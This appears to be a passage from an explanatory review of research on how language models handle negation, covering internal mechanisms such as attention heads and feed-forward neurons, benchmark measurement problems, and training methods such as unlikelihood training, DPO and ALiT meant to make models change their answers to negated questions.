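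Two patterns in the errors suggest how the models arrive at an answer. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it, although the strength of this relation varied between models. Models also tended to have a default answer to negated questions of a given type. If the default for capitals is "Paris", it is a correct answer to the negated question for every country except France. Models repeated their original answer more often when it was also their default, in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

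### One signal and a favoured substitute

Yoon and colleagues then examined the internals of four of the open models, mainly the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on questions where the model had successfully changed its answer. They measured each intervention by how much it undid the effect of "not" on the scores. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 4 points in the original question and "Paris" leads by 2 in the negated one, a change of 6 points. An intervention that cuts the lead of "Paris" to 0.5 has undone 1.5 of the 6 points, or 25%.

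By this measure, "not" has little direct influence on the last token of the prompt, since blocking the direct route undid only 1.3% of the effect of "not". Information from "not" reaches the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11 of Gemma's 48. In layers 22 to 25, it moves from those and other words to the last token.

The word "not" changes the last token's activation in much the same direction across questions, even though their answers differ. The changes had an average cosine of 0.85 with the mean change. Yoon and colleagues call this common direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it at layer 24, Gemma went back to its original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the intervention. The same subtraction had no effect on this rate in Llama 3.1-8B and raised it only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama the signal mattered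 most at layer 13, so layer 24 was probably too late.

A signal that is the same for every question can't contain the new answer. It also couldn't exclude the right city if the model added it at the end, because a fixed vector changes a word's score by the same amount in every sentence. But the signal arrives halfway through the network, so later layers can respond to it in ways that depend on the rest of the prompt. Yoon and colleagues found three such responses.

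Some heads that normally retrieve the answer attend less to "Spain" when the question is negated. One head in layer 31 gave "Spain" and its equivalents 36.3% of its attention in the original questions and 8.6% in the negated ones. This is close to the multiplication that negation requires, because a head's contribution from "Spain" is a vector multiplied by the attention weight, and negation mainly changed the weight. But an attention weight can't fall below zero, so such a head can stop promoting "Madrid" but can't suppress it, as multiplying by a polarity of −1 would.

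Other heads attend more to words like "the capital of" and promote the whole category of answers. For a question about colour, one such head promoted "color", "colour" and "pigment". This helps explain why the new answer is usually of the right kind even though the model retrieves less information about Spain.

Finally, neurons in the feed-forward blocks promote particular members of the category, mostly the same ones whatever the original answer was. To check this, the researchers trained two small sets of directions on questions without negation. One set controlled the category of the answer, such as city or sport, and the other controlled the choice within a category. Negation changed the activation very little along the first set. It shifted the activation along the second set in a similar direction for different questions, towards the model's usual substitute.

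On this account, the model can avoid "Madrid" without using the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. It retrieves less about Spain, keeps the idea of a capital city and gives a default capital as a substitute. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with the theory that people first work out the affirmative meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. The contrast may be too sharp, because one of their experiments suggests that the neurons do suppress the original answer. Doubling the changes that negation caused in 256 of them made the original answer almost 4,000 times less probable on average, and the substitute about three times less probable. Comparing "Madrid" with a third city, such as Lisbon, would show whether the neurons suppress the right answer specifically or every answer except the substitute.

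### When the shift is too small

The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. Negation reduced the attention that the head in layer 31 gave to "Spain" and its equivalents from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures, and from 36.3% to 8.6% in successes. Attention before negation was about the same in both groups, so they differ mainly in how much "not" reduced it.

To test whether this difference causes the failures, Yoon and colleagues took questions on which a model repeated its answer and strengthened the model's response to negation in two ways. They removed everything that five retrieval heads took from words like "Spain", and they doubled the changes in the 256 neurons. They picked the heads and neurons separately for each model. The table shows the percentage of these failures that remained.

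| Model | Retrieval removed | Neuron changes doubled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 84 | 76 | 67 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 95 | 59 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92 | 60 | 54 |

Changing the same number of random heads and neurons corrected far fewer answers, so these components matter. But cutting off retrieval completely in the five heads corrected only 3–16% of the failures. So the weaker drop in attention is more a sign of failure than its main cause, at least for the heads tested. Other heads may retrieve the same fact, or the model may have retrieved it in an earlier layer.

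The link between confidence and failure is also unexplained. If a model repeats confident answers because it retrieves them more strongly, the five heads should support the original answer more in failures than in successes. They didn't in any of the four models, and in the smallest they supported it less.

### How the two accounts fit together

Both studies find that information about "not" first joins the words it applies to and then reaches the last token in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1-8B, which both examined, they found this around layer 13 or 14. *How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026), a separate study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3 with a similar title, also found no late step that reverses a finished answer. Negation first became part of the information about the relation, such as "capital of", and later reduced the model's attention to the subject, which closely matches what Yoon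 and colleagues found.

The explanations of failure are closer than they look. Let $s$ be the lead that the original answer would have over the alternative without negation, and let $c$ be the amount by which "not" shifts the scores towards the alternative. The model answers correctly only if

$$c > s.$$

Sensitivity requires only that $c > 0$, so it can be near 100% while half the answers are wrong. If $c$ doesn't grow in step with $s$, the model will also fail more often on the answers it is most confident about. Zhou and colleagues disabled late attention, which lowers $s$, and concluded that a competing mechanism overrides negation. Yoon and colleagues strengthened the response to negation, which raises $c$, and concluded that negation is too weak. Either change can make $c$ exceed $s$, so neither intervention's success rules out the other explanation.

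The disagreement about construction and suppression is more substantial, but part of it comes from the methods. Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to look for words that attention pushes down within the negated prompt, while Yoon and colleagues compared the negated prompt with the affirmative one. If a head adds 3 points to "frog" in the affirmative prompt and nothing in the negated one, the second method would count the 3-point loss as suppression. The first method misses this kind of suppression, because the head is only retrieving "frog" less, not pushing it down, so the figure of 30% is probably too low.

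The tasks also differ in what the prompt provides. "Not an amphibian" names the category to avoid, and that category has well-known alternatives, such as mammals. A model could learn a link from "not gas" to "solid" much as it learns that a salmon is a fish. The prompt about the capital of Spain doesn't contain the word to avoid, "Madrid", which has no such alternative. Models would plausibly construct more in the first task and rely more on weakened retrieval and a favourite answer in the second.

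Telling a model to avoid something also primes related words, because the instruction names the thing. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told models not to mention a word and found that the word became more accessible immediately afterwards. Some middle-layer heads amplified it even though earlier layers had suppressed it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept was generally easier to recover from the activations than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder than one the prompt mentioned without forbidding it. So "not" removes part of what the name adds, which fits the combination of high sensitivity and wrong answers.

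Models can rule out a word that already appears in the text as an answer. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied models listing several answers, such as cities in a country. The model promotes all the answers it knows, then attends to those it has already given and suppresses them. A question about what is not the capital of Spain doesn't contain the word "Madrid" for the model to attend to. To use the same method, the model would have to retrieve the name before suppressing it, but the mechanism that Yoon and colleagues describe weakens that retrieval.

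It is unclear whether "construction" means building a representation of the particular phrase. "America" is a good answer to "not in Asia", but it might be a default that the model would also produce for "not in Europe" or "not in Africa". Changing Y while keeping X the same would test this, and the examples of gases and the ocean suggest that the answer depends on Y at least sometimes.

Invented words offer a stricter test, since a model can't have learned an alternative to a word it has never seen. Tariq, Cong and colleagues used such words with Gemma-2-27B in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*. They found a small set of features at layer 10 that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and they could invert the model's logical conclusion by changing these features. Evidently a larger model can apply negation to a word without knowing its opposite, though the result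 concerns logical judgements and not the choice of a substitute.

### Odd questions with many right answers

Almost nobody asks what is not the capital of Spain, so someone who heard the question might assume a slip of the tongue and answer "Madrid". A model might do the same. Critics of the early tests on BERT made a similar point about sentences with no context.

The checks on the new benchmark don't address this complaint. Yoon and colleagues used an AI judge to check that each question was grammatical, unambiguous, and negated the whole of the original, and three people did the same for a sample. They told the judge not to penalise questions for being unusual or for having many valid answers. A direct test would be to give the models a reason for the question, such as a quiz that asks for one wrong option, and measure how much the repetition falls.

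Oddness can't fully explain the failures, however. "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:" is a reasonable prompt, and models did poorly on a set of prompts that included this wording. If a model had ignored "not" as a mistake, we would also expect no internal response to it. The response was present in failures but weaker than in successes, which is still compatible with a model that partly treats the word as a mistake.

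The large number of right answers to a negated phrase is a more serious problem for the measurements. Suppose that after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model divides 90% of its probability equally among a hundred animals that are not amphibians, and gives 5% to "frog". Each right answer has a probability of 0.9%, so "frog" is more probable than "dog" and the item counts as a failure, even though a word drawn at random from the model's predictions would be right nine times out of ten. When "indeed" replaces "not", the probability is divided among fewer words, because there are few familiar amphibians.

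Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with several right and wrong answers per prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to 53–64%, still far below the 89–97% on affirmative ones. But they averaged the answers' scores instead of adding up the probabilities of all the right answers, so their measure didn't account for how many right answers there were. The same issue affects the other study's results for open models, which always gave their single most probable answer. "Madrid" could come first with a probability of 10% if the other 90% were spread over hundreds of other cities.

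A model that always gives its most probable answer still gets the question wrong in that case, so the failures are real in practice, but they are weaker evidence that the model represents the question incorrectly. Part of the contrast with hierarchy also comes from how much each prompt narrows the choice of answers. "A robin is a" has a few good completions, all supported by what the model has learned about robins. "A robin is not a" rules out some completions but gives no reason to prefer any of the others, so the model needs something like a default preference to settle on one.

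### Training models to change their answers

Attempts to fix the problem by training began with BERT. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, used pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." The first sentence establishes the fact, so "soul" is a wrong completion of the second. Training then minimised

$$-\log\big(1 - p(\text{soul})\big),$$

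which is close to zero when "soul" is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. This is called unlikelihood training. To protect what BERT already knew, the researchers mixed in affirmative sentences and penalised any change in its predictions for them.

On the negated facts that Kassner and Schütze had created, the model's top answer was the one the negation ruled out in about 4% of cases on average, down from 9%. The training had penalised that word without specifying what should replace it, and the new answers were only sometimes good. The model completed "iOS is not developed by" with "Microsoft", where BERT had "Apple". For "Charles Nodier did not die in", however, its top three answers changed from "Paris", "office" and "France" to "vain", "error" and "doubt". "Did not die in vain" is good English, but it is no longer about where the writer died.

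Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence coherently follows another. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the model had to accept "It didn't display any images" and reject "It displayed some images". The researchers removed negations as often as they added them, so the model couldn't find the right answer just by checking for "not". On CondaQA, the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48% to 57%. The share of groups of passages with differing negation in which it got every version right rose from 2% to 18%. For the larger RoBERTa, this share rose less, from 30% to 34%.

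Their models also almost stopped giving the forbidden answers to Kassner and Schütze's negated facts. Rezaei and Blanco point out that this proves little, because a model that answered at random whenever it read "not" would also make almost no errors on that test. More recently, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trained models on examples of negation written by a language model. This greatly improved the performance of text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole passages) on tests of negation. It also improved a language model's handling of negation, but slightly reduced its performance in mathematics.

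Yoon and colleagues based their method on the finding that models already shift their scores in the right direction. The method, ALiT, records a model's scores for the original question and the negated one, and extends the difference between them:

$$\text{target} = \text{original} + \beta\,(\text{negated} - \text{original}), \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

It picks the smallest $\beta$ that puts another word as far ahead of the original answer as the original answer was ahead before. Suppose the scores are 10 for "Madrid" and 6 for "Paris" in the original question, and 9 and 7 in the negated one. "Not" has moved each score by only one point, so "Madrid" still leads. With $\beta = 4$, each score moves by four points, giving 6 for "Madrid" and 10 for "Paris", so "Paris" now leads by 4, as "Madrid" did. If the original scores had been 10 and 8, $\beta = 2$ would have been enough. More confident answers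 therefore get a stronger correction. Training adjusts the model to produce the target scores for negated questions while keeping its answers to the original questions unchanged.

The researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on questions from one benchmark, PopQA, and compared ALiT with three other methods: unlikelihood training, ordinary fine-tuning on substitute answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a substitute to the original answer. They took the substitutes from the model's answers to other questions of the same type. In each pair of percentages below, the first is for new PopQA questions and the second for the five other benchmarks. Diversity is 100 minus the share of the most common answer within each category.

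| Method | Answer changed | Right category | Diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58, 47 | 100, 97 | 91, 80 | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 97, 85 | 100, 98 | 87, 76 | 77.7 |
| Unlikelihood | 100, 89 | 54, 58 | 75, 84 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuning on substitutes | 97, 87 | 100, 99 | 8, 39 | 77.0 |
| DPO | 100, 99 | 43, 53 | 74, 84 | 77.4 |

After unlikelihood training, the model avoided the original answer, but only about half of its new answers were in the right category. The same side effect had appeared in BERT five years earlier. With DPO, even fewer were in the right category, although every substitute in its training data was. DPO rewards only the relative probability of two answers, so a model can meet the objective by making the original answer very improbable, whatever replaces it.

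After fine-tuning on substitutes, the model still gave answers in the right category, but it repeated the same one over and over. On PopQA, the most common answer in each category made up 92% of the total. This probably happened because each question had many right answers. The training substitutes were chosen at random, so the best prediction was an almost even spread over, say, all cities. A model that always gives its most probable answer will then pick the same slightly more probable city nearly every time.

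ALiT avoids both problems because its target comes from the model's own response to each question, but this could also strengthen an answer the model already favours. To check, Yoon and colleagues split the questions by whether the original answer was also the model's favourite. Fine-tuning on substitutes lowered the rate of changed answers from 34% to 19% when it was, and raised the rate from 53% to 95% when it wasn't. ALiT raised both rates, to 40% and 67% respectively. These two figures are difficult to reconcile with the overall rates of 97% and 85%, which should fall between them, so the breakdown may weight the questions differently. Either way, ALiT still did much worse when the model's favourite was the answer it had to avoid.

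These results all come from questions where "not" should change the answer. A model could do well on them by learning to change its answer whenever it sees the word. A model following that rule would get "What is the capital of Spain, which is not in Africa?" wrong, because the answer is still Madrid. Scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed after ALiT, which suggests it did no widespread damage, but those benchmarks weren't designed to catch this error.
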